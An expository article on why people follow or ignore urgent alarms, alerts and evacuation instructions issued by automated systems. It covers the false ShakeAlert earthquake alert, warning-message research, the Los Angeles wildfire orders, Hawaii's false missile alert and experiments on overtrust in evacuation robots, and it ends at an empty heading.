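# Human compliance with urgent instructions issued by automated systems

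## What an urgent machine instruction is and how it reaches people

An urgent instruction is a message telling a person to act at once, with little or no time to check it. Examples include a smoke alarm, a tornado warning and a cockpit voice telling a pilot to climb. Software may detect the danger, write the message or send it, and in some systems it does all three.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's (USGS) early warning system, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Phones around San Francisco Bay, some 180 miles away, buzzed with the words "DROP! COVER! HOLD ON!", a Reuters witness reported. According to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), the system had misinterpreted data from five seismometers and sent the alert automatically. Anyone who got under a desk that morning acted sensibly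 on the information they had, although there was no need to take cover.

### The chain from detection to action

An alert begins with data from a sensor, such as a seismometer or a camera on a ridge, or with a report from an emergency caller. Detection turns those signals into a claim about the world, such as that the ground has just moved near Carson City. The decision to alert is a separate step, since most of what sensors pick up doesn't warrant an alert. MyShake, an earthquake app that four million Californians have downloaded, sends alerts only for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or higher, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. People chose that threshold before any particular earthquake. Much of the human judgement in automated warning is likewise made in advance, and software later applies it to a case that none of those people has seen.

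The wording must then name a protective action (what the warning asks people to do, such as sheltering, evacuating or dropping to the ground). For an earthquake, the same few words work for nearly everyone. A wildfire evacuation order is harder to write because the right road out depends on where the fire is going. An alert may be sent through several channels at once. The December alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US government's system for messaging phones, and through MyShake and the phones' own operating systems. The issuer, meaning the person, agency, company or system in whose name an instruction goes out, may therefore not be the one that displays the message.

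After receiving an alert, people may look for confirmation from other people and sources before acting, a search known as milling. The time for this is limited by the lead time, which is the interval between when an alert could go out and when the harm arrives. Lead time may be seconds for an earthquake and days for a hurricane, and the receiver gets only what remains after detection, decision, wording and delivery. The receiver also sees the least of the evidence, since someone in Oakland with a buzzing phone cannot inspect five seismometers near the Nevada border.

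After people act on an alert, they should receive a correction or an all-clear. In December, USGS announced on X that it had cancelled the alerts, in a post reproduced by 2 News Nevada (2025). A post like that reaches the people who look for it. True alerts also need an all-clear, because evacuees have to be told when they can go home.

### Where a person may stand in the chain

People and machines can divide the sending of an instruction in four ways.

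| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides and sends | Weighs the reports and issues the instruction | Nothing goes out | A county official orders an evacuation |
| The machine proposes and a person approves | Reads the proposed message and releases it or holds it back | Nothing goes out | A dispatcher releases a warning that software has drafted |
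| The machine sends and a person can cancel | Watches, and stops a bad instruction in time | The instruction goes out | A fire panel gives the front desk one minute before it sounds the evacuation signal |
| The machine sends alone | Sets the rules beforehand, and corrects afterwards | The instruction goes out | ShakeAlert |

The third column matters because people use "human oversight" for both of the middle arrangements, which have opposite results when the overseer is asleep, on another call or unsure. A system that needs approval sends nothing if the overseer doesn't respond, while one that only allows a veto sends the alert anyway. Which is better depends on whether a missed alert or a false one would do more damage.

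A veto also has to come before people act. USGS canceled the December alert, but anyone who was going to drop to the floor had already done so, so the cancellation was a correction, not a veto, and ShakeAlert stays in the bottom row. People can still be held accountable for the results of a system in that row. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reports that California lawmakers were asking for an explanation within about a week.

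Real systems don't fit these rows exactly. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the policy programme Aspen Digital held workshops and interviews with 49 emergency managers and other experts. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that one official described dispatch software, then being built in her city, that would automate "human-approved notifications". This probably means that a person approves each message. But it could also describe a system in which someone approves a set of templates months before the software sends them, which is much closer to a machine sending messages alone.

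The boundary of the top row is also unclear. In *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), a podcast from the US research organisation RAND, Glen Woodbury imagines a tool that combines fire spread, weather, traffic and camera data to flag a changing evacuation problem. He rightly says that the emergency manager still makes the decision, but a manager who learns of the problem only through the tool is limited to deciding about what it flags.

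### Following, ignoring and trusting silence

Compliance means doing what an alert or instruction says when it comes, as when an office worker hears the fire bell and walks down the stairs. Reliance means taking no precaution while the system is silent, because one assumes that silence means safety. For example, a driver may change lanes without looking over their shoulder because the blind-spot light is off. A person can be low in compliance and high in reliance. They may ignore every smoke alarm, assuming burnt toast set it off, and still fall asleep with a candle lit because they have a smoke alarm.

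Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, or despite contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Wrongful compliance means following an instruction that is false, mistaken or forged, as when a customer receives a text in a bank's name warning of an attack on her account and moves her savings to the "safe" account it gives. The two often occur together, but not always. People in the Bay Area who took cover after a false alert in December had no contrary evidence in front of them to ignore. Attributing every such response to gullibility would blame the recipients for a fault that occurred before the alert reached them.

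An alert may be right or wrong, and people may follow it or ignore it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The alert is right | The alert is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People follow it | They protect themselves in time | Wrongful compliance: they bear the cost and danger of the action for nothing, or walk into harm |
| People ignore it | The harm reaches people who had a warning | Nothing happens, and ignoring the alert looks wise |

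People can die from ignoring a true alert, for example by staying in the path of a flood, but they can also die from obeying a false one, because protective actions carry their own dangers. Evacuating a hospital means moving patients who are safer in bed. An order naming the wrong road can lead drivers into a fire they would otherwise have avoided, and a forged report of a gunman can send armed police to a family's door. False alarms do more harm when people have to do more to comply. The December alert was about the least harmful kind, since getting under a desk does almost no harm.

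False alarms may also do delayed harm. In the cry-wolf effect, they lower compliance with later alerts, so a wrong alert today can lead people to ignore a correct one next year. This may happen even in the table's harmless-looking case, where someone ignores a wrong alert and comes to no harm, because that person has learned that ignoring an alert can be safe.

The table leaves out some cases. An alert can be partly wrong. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, told Reuters that ShakeAlert had exaggerated magnitudes or depths before, but to his knowledge had never issued a false alert like December's. A warning can also be right about the danger and wrong about what to do. The table also omits missed alerts, which give people nothing to obey or ignore. These are the cases where reliance on the system does harm, because people who would have kept watch without it are not watching.

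Raising the threshold for sending an alert reduces false alerts but increases missed events. The emergency managers who spoke to Greenberg and Anderson feared both errors. They worried that with too much information they would misjudge the key signs, and then fail to act or take the wrong action.

### Who is on the receiving end

The same message can affect members of the public and trained operators differently. Members of the public have usually had no training and have few ways to check the message. They may receive a given kind of alert only once in their lives, perhaps while in bed. A trained operator, such as a pilot or a control-room engineer, can compare the alarm with other instruments and has a procedure for responding to it. The operator may also have heard that alarm many times, which can improve or worsen the response.

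Officials who pass alerts on are both receivers and issuers. One rural emergency manager told Greenberg and Anderson of constantly filtering "white noise" to pick out what matters and relay it to community partners who need it. These officials' judgement matters more than that of other receivers, because their mistakes spread to everyone they alert, and a sceptical official can stop a false alert before it spreads. Broadcasters hold a similar position, though they are not officials. KQED noted that the television station KTVU reported the December earthquake as news, so some viewers will have seen what looked like a second source but was only a repeat of the first.

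### How far AI has entered the chain

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey published in August, provides the widest count of AI in this field. The survey found 1,179 AI-enabled products, from 717 companies, that could support emergency management in the United States. It defines AI broadly, as any computing that performs tasks that would require intelligence in a human, so the count includes weather models, smoke-spotting cameras and chatbots.

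The products bunch near the start of the chain. Some 516 of them monitor hazards or pool information about them, while 131 serve public information, alerts and protective guidance, and only 37 help with the decision to order a protective action. (A product can count under more than one heading.) The group of 131 is the one that touches the public most directly, and it is a mixed lot:

- Mass notification platforms, such as Everbridge Public Warning and CodeRED, send alerts to a chosen area by text, voice call, siren and other channels.
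- Drafting assistants compose emergency messages, and other tools translate them into dozens of languages.
- Google SOS Alerts and similar services show official warnings in search results, maps or apps.
- BEACON captures government alerts and rebroadcasts them on radio, television and streaming services in a synthetic voice.
- Systems for single buildings connect sensors, including gun detectors, to notification devices on the premises.

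BEACON automates the relay's job, which saves time and also removes a point at which a person who doubted an alert might have held it back. Most products in the group send the same message to everyone in an area. Jensen and colleagues found few that tailor the advice to the recipient, for example to someone with limited mobility.

The researchers found much less AI in the last steps of the chain. They describe delivering alerts, issuing orders and physically moving people as still "largely rules-based or human-driven". They relied on public information, mostly from the companies themselves, and did not observe any product in use. But vendors have good reason to advertise any AI they use, and their descriptions of the sending step don't mention it, so that step probably doesn't use AI.

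The term "rules-based" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a rules-based system can send alerts without a person checking them first. It might, for example, send one whenever a reading crosses a threshold. If a learned model does the detecting and a fixed rule does the sending, the model's errors reach the public unchecked. A buyer of a product that connects gun detection to building alarms would most want to know whether a person reviews a detection before the alarm goes off.

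AI tools can also be available without being widely used. Jensen and colleagues take their main adoption figures from a national study of emergency management offices, described in IAEM's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), which drew on more than 1,700 emergency managers. Only 11 percent of local offices and 11 percent of state offices had AI in house, while 23 percent of local offices and 58 percent of state offices had access of any kind. Nearly 24 percent of local jurisdictions responded, compared with 73 percent of states. Better-staffed local offices were probably more likely to respond, which would make the local figures too high.

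These numbers are for 2025 and cover AI used for any purpose, so the share of offices using it to warn the public must be smaller. Jessica Jensen says in RAND's podcast that the evidence since then is anecdotal but suggests a good deal of experimenting within each organisation's limits.

An office that does want to buy will have trouble finding out how far to trust the product. About 78 percent of the products on the list stop working without a continuous online connection, which is one of the first things a disaster may cut. A warning tool that loses its connection stops sending alerts, and the silence looks like safety to people who rely on it. Fewer than 1 percent of products come with a claim that the company follows either of the two main standards for governing AI. Independent auditors can certify a company under one of these, ISO/IEC 42001, but the other, a voluntary framework from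 the US standards institute NIST, has no certification, so outsiders cannot confirm that a company follows it. Jensen and colleagues point out that missing public evidence does not prove bad governance. Still, it leaves buyers depending mostly on what sellers choose to disclose, and even a certificate would only cover how a company manages its AI in general, not how often its alerts are right.

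## How people decide whether to act on a warning

A correct alert protects nobody until the person who receives it acts, which may take minutes or hours. The best-known account of what happens in that time is the Protective Action Decision Model, which draws on decades of research into floods, hurricanes, eruptions and chemical accidents. Lindell and Perry (2012) set out its revised form in *The Protective Action Decision Model*.

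### The steps from warning to action

People learn of a danger by seeing or hearing it, by noticing what others are doing, or by receiving a warning. People who can hear a tornado roaring need little explanation, but they cannot sense radiation, so they depend entirely on someone telling them about it.

A warning has to reach people, and they have to notice and understand it, before they can weigh it. In Saragosa, Texas, residents who routinely listened to Spanish-language stations missed the tornado warnings broadcast by an English-language radio station. Other people hear a warning but don't understand it because it uses terms few people know, such as "millirem," a unit of radiation dose.

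The person then draws on their existing beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions and the people involved, including whether the issuer is expert and honest. They use these beliefs to answer five questions.

| Step | Question | What can hold a person up |
|---|---|---|
| Believing | Is there a real threat? | People tend to go on treating a situation as normal when the evidence is against it |
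| Taking it personally | Do I need to protect myself? | They can't tell whether they are inside the danger area |
| Looking for options | What could I do? | The advice has gaps, as when a notice to boil drinking water leaves out ice and toothbrushing |
| Choosing | Which option is best? | Some options exclude each other, such as leaving and sheltering indoors |
| Starting | Do I have to do it now? | Acting uses up time and money, so people put it off |

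Milling can happen at any of these steps. Someone who cannot answer a question works out what they need to know, who might know it and whether they need it immediately. They ask, then return to the question. Even someone who has answered all five questions may be unable to leave, because the family's only car is at work or the children are still at school. Lindell and Perry note that families are unlikely to evacuate until they have reunited or agreed on a place to meet.

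Few people go through every step in order. People may comply immediately with an extremely credible or powerful issuer that explains nothing, and in an emergency they can cover all the steps in a few minutes. When the lead time is a few seconds, as with many earthquake alerts, they presumably have to settle most of the questions beforehand, which is a good argument for drills.

The model is more useful for identifying where a response can stall than for predicting who will act. Lindell and Perry concede that researchers still don't entirely know what leads people to protect themselves. The model also describes how one person decides, but households make many of these decisions together. Savitt and Ge (2019), in *Intra-family Decision Making in Disaster Evacuations*, point out that it does not explain how household members negotiate and improvise their way to a decision.

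*Risk Communication Emergency Response Preparedness* reports a test of the model in a community beside petrochemical plants, using telephone surveys of 400 residents at a time in four years between 1995 and 2012. Residents' views of the protective action and of what others expected of them predicted whether they intended to shelter indoors after a chemical release, but their view of the threat did not. This may not count heavily against the model, because people who have lived next to a chemical plant for years have probably made up their minds about the threat and now disagree mainly about whether shutting the windows would work. The result still suggests that making an alert more frightening won't necessarily make people more compliant.

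### Why people check before they act

Checking a warning before acting on it is usually reasonable, because protective action has downsides and a short alert seldom contains enough information to show that it is worthwhile. According to Lindell and Perry, people look for more information when they believe they have more time than they need to protect themselves. They typically turn to a different source through a different channel. For example, someone who gets a text message may switch on the television or ring a neighbour. They may contact many people over a period of minutes to hours. Those who get confirmation are more likely to comply, but they comply later. If the replies are vague or contradictory, the person may keep checking until it is too late to act.

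Lindell and Perry say that panic is rare in disasters, and that people who respond badly more often lack information than the ability to think. Panic here means something like blind flight, not just fear. A terrified person may still make a sensible choice about which room to hide in. Officials have often worried more about panic than about delay, but if Lindell and Perry are right, an official who withholds details to keep people calm is likely to slow them down, because they will look for those details elsewhere.

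Not all the evidence supports milling as a general reaction to warnings. *A Walk in the Park?* describes an experiment with weather-app warnings in a virtual city. Participants who received a warning were no more inclined to look for information than those who didn't, but participants who felt more anxious at that moment were more inclined to look. No storm can hurt anyone in a virtual city, so participants had less reason to look for information, and the result shouldn't count for much against decades of research on real disasters. But it does fit the idea that people check because they feel unsure and threatened, and not merely because they received a warning.

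### Five evacuations of one station

*To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) describes five evacuations staged at an underground station in Newcastle, in the north of England. The local transport authority wanted to know how well its communication system would work in an emergency. The evacuations differed in what passengers heard and from whom, and they showed how much the wording of a warning matters.

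| What passengers got | People on the concourse began to move after | People at the foot of the escalators began to move after | Length of the evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm bell only | 8:15 | 9:00 | 14:47 |
| Staff giving directions | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
| A general announcement to evacuate | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Staff and more specific announcements | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| Fuller announcements giving the reason and the way out | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

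People who heard only the bell carried on with what they were doing for eight or nine minutes, which could have killed them in a real fire. Passengers who hear only a bell don't know what has happened, whether it concerns them or where they should go, so nearly every question in the model remains unanswered.

In the third evacuation, a general announcement got people on the concourse moving in little more than a minute, but those at the foot of the escalators stayed there for over seven. They had heard that they should leave but not how, which was enough information for people near the street but not for people a level below. Once the announcements became specific, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared.

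Proulx and Sime ran each arrangement once, in a single station, so the one-minute difference between the last two results could easily be chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the nine-minute difference between the bell and the best announcements. The last evacuation is the most relevant to automated systems, because loudspeaker announcements did at least as well as staff on the spot. However, those announcements were based on good information and told people what was going on and which way to go.

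Explanation also helps when people are already doing as they are told. In a field trial of mass decontamination, where responders wash a crowd after a chemical release, volunteers received standard instructions, brief instructions or a fuller version based on psychological theory. *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes* reports that 38 percent felt confused with the standard instructions, 24 percent with the brief ones and 12 percent with the fuller version. No one who received the fuller version attributed nervousness to poor communication, compared with 38 percent of those who received standard instructions.

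### What a message has to contain

A phone alert has only a few lines to tell people what they need to know. Researchers have long held that a warning should cover five things: who is sending it, what the hazard is, where it will strike, when to act and what to do. But they had not established which of these matter most or how much space they need.

In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) showed volunteers alerts about invented emergencies. They asked how well the volunteers understood and believed the alerts, whether they felt in danger and whether they would look for more information. For each measure, the researchers calculated the share of volunteers who scored above a cutoff near the middle of all the scores. The team included Dennis Mileti, Jeannette Sutton and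 Michele Wood, who together have done much of the work in this field.

Bean and colleagues had 468 people read a long alert about a radiological emergency, either complete or with one of the five elements missing. Without the instructions, the share with a good grasp of what to do fell from 52 to 17 percent, and the share strongly inclined to look for information rose from 46 to 66 percent. Without the description of the hazard, the share who felt personally at risk fell from 50 to 33 percent. So people need to be told both what to do and why.

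Leaving out the issuer did not measurably reduce readers' understanding of the warning, their belief in it or their sense of danger. The anonymous version scored a little higher on several measures, though probably by chance. The result is slightly alarming because it seems that a detailed, urgent message can persuade readers without naming its issuer. However, the volunteers knew they were in an experiment and had no reason to suspect a forgery.

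When an alert did name its issuer, people disagreed about whom to believe. In focus groups in Denver, most readers of the short alerts trusted the city's police over the Department of Homeland Security because they knew the police, but others asked what a police department could know about radiation. Most readers of the long version instead trusted the department more, and one participant who saw the police named on it thought "nope, they got hacked or something". Naming the issuer therefore helps if it is a plausible source for that danger, but an implausible one can make people doubt the alert.

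People understood and believed much longer alerts better in a laboratory experiment with 155 participants. Wireless Emergency Alerts in the United States were then limited to 90 characters. Of those who read a standard 90-character alert, 33 percent scored high on understanding and belief, compared with 80 percent of those who read a 1,380-character alert. The share who scored high on the urge to search for more information fell from 54 to 29 percent. Increasing the length from 90 to 140 characters made almost no difference. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that longer messages left people less inclined to seek confirmation.

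The emergency managers in the focus groups accepted that only the long alert contained enough information to keep people safe, but they still preferred 140 characters because they thought the public wouldn't read more. Their concern is reasonable, since someone on a motorway may not read to the end as a volunteer at a desk does. All these experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Yet even the managers were not satisfied with the short alerts. One said, "I don't think I would take shelter first," and explained that they would try to find out more.

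Bean and colleagues surveyed 496 residents who had received a phone alert during the September 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado. More than a quarter had thought the message wasn't meant for them, although it said "in this area", and residents interpreted "proceed to higher ground" in widely different ways. Those whose messages included a web link started checking the media and avoiding flooded areas sooner. People's level of fear was unrelated to how long they delayed.

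Showing readers their own position on a map may clear up the confusion about "this area." In another of the experiments, the share who felt personally at risk rose from 48 to 64 percent when the alert included a map marking both the danger zone and the reader's position. A map showing only the zone didn't help, and the share was 43 percent. Readers apparently want to know where they are in relation to the danger, which they have to work out for themselves if the map shows only the zone.

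The limit has since gone up to 360 characters. *Alerts and Warnings on Short Messaging Channels* (Sutton and Kuligowski, 2019) gave officials templates based on the research, and *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that 360-character alerts were more likely than 90-character ones to cover all five elements. But a large majority of the alerts still leave something out, according to *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, August 2026). *Ember Alerts* (Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues, 2023) analysed alerts sent during US wildfires and stressed the need to confirm that recipients can understand and act on them.

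Standard wording seems to help. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary alerts with alerts built from a fixed vocabulary and procedure, for hazards ranging from blackouts to chemical releases. Readers understood the standardised alerts better, believed them more and felt more able to follow their instructions. These alerts did better even than ordinary alerts that were complete, so the gain did not come only from adding missing information. But templates still need to vary by hazard. In *Content Mapping*, the harm from leaving out a given element differed between a wildfire and a chemical release. This is to be expected, since someone who can already see smoke has less need to be told that there is a fire.

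### Orders to leave in the Los Angeles fires

On 7 January 2025, wildfires broke out in Pacific Palisades and near Altadena, on opposite sides of Los Angeles. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) bases its rates of compliance with the evacuation orders on where people went, which avoids the usual problem of relying on their memories months later. In the Palisades evacuation zones, compliance peaked at about 60 percent within the first few days after the orders. Some places with heavy building damage had low evacuation rates.

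The 60 percent figure may overstate compliance, because location data can show that someone left but not why. Darrin Hurwitz and his wife left home after seeing how fast the flames were moving in the nearby hills, more than an hour before the evacuation order reached his phone, according to PBS's *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire*. In location data, a couple like that can look like people who obeyed an order. Facebook's users are also not a random sample of residents. They probably include proportionally fewer frail and elderly people, in which case the true rate of departure may have been lower.

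In west Altadena, the problem was instead that the evacuation order came late. The county ordered the eastern side of the town to evacuate within about an hour of the fire's start at 6:18 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025), the county did not order the western side out until after 3 a.m., and 18 people died there. In the Facebook data, departures from the west began to rise only after the order and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 8 January. Some of those who stayed until then were probably asleep or couldn't see the flames. Others may have known that their neighbours to the east had been told to leave and taken the lack of an order as a sign that they were safe, which is a dangerous form of reliance.

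People who trust a warning don't always leave, and staying isn't always a mistake. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* reports a survey of 362 people in cyclone-prone Bangladesh, in which 94 percent trusted emergency warnings but only 63 percent had evacuated in the most recent severe cyclone. About half of those who stayed did so because their houses were sturdy. They had believed the warning but judged, perhaps correctly, that home was a good enough shelter. A low compliance rate can therefore mean that people doubted the order, that they had no way of following it, or that it covered people who didn't need to leave.

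### A false order in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, followed by "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." A state employee had sent it during an exercise, believing the attack was real. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Two studies of how people responded to Hawaii's false missile alert seem to contradict each other. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *'Death was not in the agenda for the day'*, surveyed people who had lived through the alert. Most of them did not seek shelter immediately and spent the time looking for more information, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Harlow's *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert* reports that a majority looked on social media or asked family and friends. Gissing and Avci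 (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed media interviews with 207 people and found that 136, about two thirds, took protective action. They estimated that 64 may not have tried to check the alert.

Much of the contradiction comes from what counts as action. The 136 people Gissing and Avci count as acting include those who called or texted others to alert them (23) or to express their feelings (22), packed emergency items (17) or gathered their families (16). Lindell and Perry would class much of this as relaying a warning or preparing to act on it. At most 70 people, about a third of the 207, headed for shelter: 43 sought it inside the building they were in, 15 tried to leave a building for somewhere safer and 12 came in from the open. If only heading for shelter counts as action, the interviews also show that a minority acted.

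The two studies also differ in timing. The survey result concerns people who sought shelter immediately, while Gissing and Avci counted anything an interviewee mentioned doing during the false alarm. A man who spent five minutes on Twitter and then got into the bath with his children would correctly be counted as milling in the survey and as taking protective action in the interviews.

Neither group of respondents was representative. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, so their sample probably overrepresented people who would go online to check an alert. Gissing and Avci relied on people whom reporters had chosen to quote, and reporters are more likely to quote a hotel guest who ran to the basement than one who went back to sleep. Hotels were the most common location among their interviewees, with 39 people.

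The interviews are weakest as evidence of who checked the alert, because reporters didn't ask everyone the same questions and someone who doesn't mention checking may have done it anyway. The ways of checking that Gissing and Avci list, from social media (26) to calling the authorities (3), add up to 87 mentions. Even if each mention came from a different person and all 64 presumed non-checkers really didn't check, there are at least 56 other people whose interviews don't show whether they checked. The figure of 64 suggests that a fair number of people acted on the alert alone, but it can't support a percentage for Hawaii as a whole.

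Tweets posted during and just after the alert are a third source, and they don't depend on anyone's memory. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. In the first period, one of the four main themes was people trying to find out whether the alert was genuine. In the second, people wrote about not having known how to shelter from a missile. People who tweet use social media to find things out, so this sample is biased in the same direction as the survey.

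The sources agree more closely about panic. Jennifer Trivedi of the University of Delaware interviewed residents and visitors in Hawaii, arriving two days after the false alarm. UDaily's *False-alarm lessons* quotes her as "somewhat surprised at how calm people were", though most were confused about what to do. Among Gissing and Avci's interviewees, 21 described themselves as panicked and 51 as fearful, and 25 had seen others running. But people should run for cover if a missile is coming. MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) describes how Jonathan Scheuer and his family went to their guest bedroom, then decided the ground floor would be safer. They were badly frightened, and were working through the middle of Lindell and Perry's list with no help from the alert.

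The state had also given people a reason to doubt the warning, because its earlier guidance was to take shelter once an attack siren sounded, according to MPR News. Anyone who remembered this would have listened for a siren, and sixteen of Gissing and Avci's interviewees did. Four of the 16 people who took no action at all said they had concluded, correctly, that the warning was false because no siren had sounded. Another seven did nothing because they thought nothing could be done, so confirming the warning would not have changed their response.

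People who looked online could learn fairly soon that the alert was false. Congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard had tweeted this by 8:19 a.m., according to the Star-Advertiser's *Researchers surveying public on social media use during false missile alert*, and 16 percent of DeYoung's respondents said they saw and shared her tweet. For them, checking online, a form of milling, shortened a 38-minute ordeal to about 12 minutes. It also spared some of them from actions they might have taken next, such as speeding across town to fetch their children.

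Twelve minutes is also about how long a real missile would have taken to hit, which Gissing and Avci put at 12 to 15 minutes. In a real attack, anyone who waited for a reliable answer before taking shelter would have used up nearly all the lead time, and no reassuring tweet would have come. Checking first protected people that morning but would have left them in the open during a real attack, and it was the only way they could find out whether the attack was real.

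Checking a warning is easy when the lead time is long but may be impossible when it is short. Even then, people can check while taking the easiest protective actions, for example by looking at a phone while they stay indoors away from the windows. They can't do this while driving through smoke or carrying a patient downstairs.

Better messages reduce milling, the time people spend seeking confirmation before they act, for false alerts as well as true ones. The experiments on content and length measured whether people understood and believed an alert, but none tested whether they could tell a true one from a false one. Hawaii's false missile alert was a poor message by the standards of that research because it named no issuer, gave no time of impact and did not explain what sort of shelter to look for. A complete message, whether written by a person or by software, would probably have sent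 more people to shelter sooner and kept them there longer.

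## When people follow a machine that is wrong

During a false missile alert in Hawaii, many people looked for confirmation before taking shelter. By contrast, volunteers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) a few years earlier had followed a robot's directions out of a smoky building, even though half of them had just watched the same robot get lost.

### The robot in the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a guide robot in a fire after seeing it perform badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. The robot led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first entered the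 wrong room and drove in a circle twice. The volunteers then completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, while the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

In the main experiment, 26 volunteers opened a door and saw smoke and a robot they had seen earlier, now lit up in red and pointing its arms to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had already seen it make a mistake.

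The other 16 of the team's 42 volunteers took part in small follow-ups. In some, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. According to the technology site Gizmodo, two people squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit they knew.

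*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it. Two of the 27 only stood next to it in a smoky corridor, so 25 of the 29 followed it. The two who did neither were presumably the two who walked away from the dark room. If so, everyone who had heard an experimenter call the robot broken still went where it pointed.

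### Why the result is weaker than it looks

Only 13 people in the main experiment saw the robot fail. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, all 13 people in a group that size would follow it about once in 18 tries. Most of the volunteers were college students.

A more serious problem is that the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly wrong. It pointed to a real exit, and the smoke was in the corridor the volunteers had come in by, so they could reasonably have supposed that the robot had information about where the fire was. Those who followed it overlooked its bad record, but they weren't obeying an instruction that looked wrong. The robot gave an instruction like that only in the dark-room test, where two out of six people obeyed it.

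The volunteers also had reason to trust the people running the experiment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told them they were testing the robot's ability to guide, so following it was arguably what they had agreed to do. Several volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, according to Wagner and colleagues, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Ethics boards don't let researchers put people in real danger, so no experiment of this kind can fully rule out that volunteers follow the robot because they assume they are safe.

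Many volunteers did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues accept that this may not count as trust, because trust requires having another option in mind and rejecting it. Some 81 percent agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred this from what they had just done. The difference may not matter much for safety, because a person who sees only the robot will go where it points whether or not they trust it.

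### Later tests

People had been much less forgiving in the same team's online simulations. In one, players had 30 seconds to escape a maze, and the number who chose to use a robot guide again fell by half after a single bad experience with it.

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2020) reports a larger simulation with 480 people. A robot led each person through a virtual office to a meeting room, and then an emergency began with a 40-second countdown. The eight groups differed in whether the robot had made a mistake on the way to the room, whether a crowd was running in the other direction, and whether one robot led people out or a chain of stationary robots pointed to the exit.

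| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that stood and pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, the crowd deterred people from following it more than its earlier mistake did, and almost no one followed when both were present. Few people followed the directions of the stationary robots, which are probably the closer match for the one at Georgia Tech, even when those robots had made no mistake. After a similar mistake, everyone followed a pointing robot in a real corridor, but only about a fifth of people did so on a screen.

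*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people trust a faulty robot more when they feel in danger, and that they may be shifting responsibility onto it. That would explain the difference between the results on screen and those in the smoke-filled corridor, but it is hard to reconcile with the volunteers who said they hadn't felt in danger. Distraction may matter just as much, since a brightly lit robot in a smoky corridor takes up most of a person's attention. That would fit with so many volunteers missing the exit sign.

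Evidence from physical robots is more limited than the fame of the 2016 result might suggest. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, says that his laboratory had "mixed results" when it tried to confirm its simulations with real robots. He knew of only one test of a physical evacuation robot outside his own group's research, in which about 12 percent of evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

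His group at Penn State has since run more physical evacuations. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) used video of 14 people to predict how evacuees move. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that nearly seventy people had taken part by later that year. These experiments focus on movement, such as a person's speed and distance from the robot. Some variations that would reveal more about wrongful compliance were still only planned, including one where the robot changes its directions halfway and one where other people ignore it.

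### Obedience to robots

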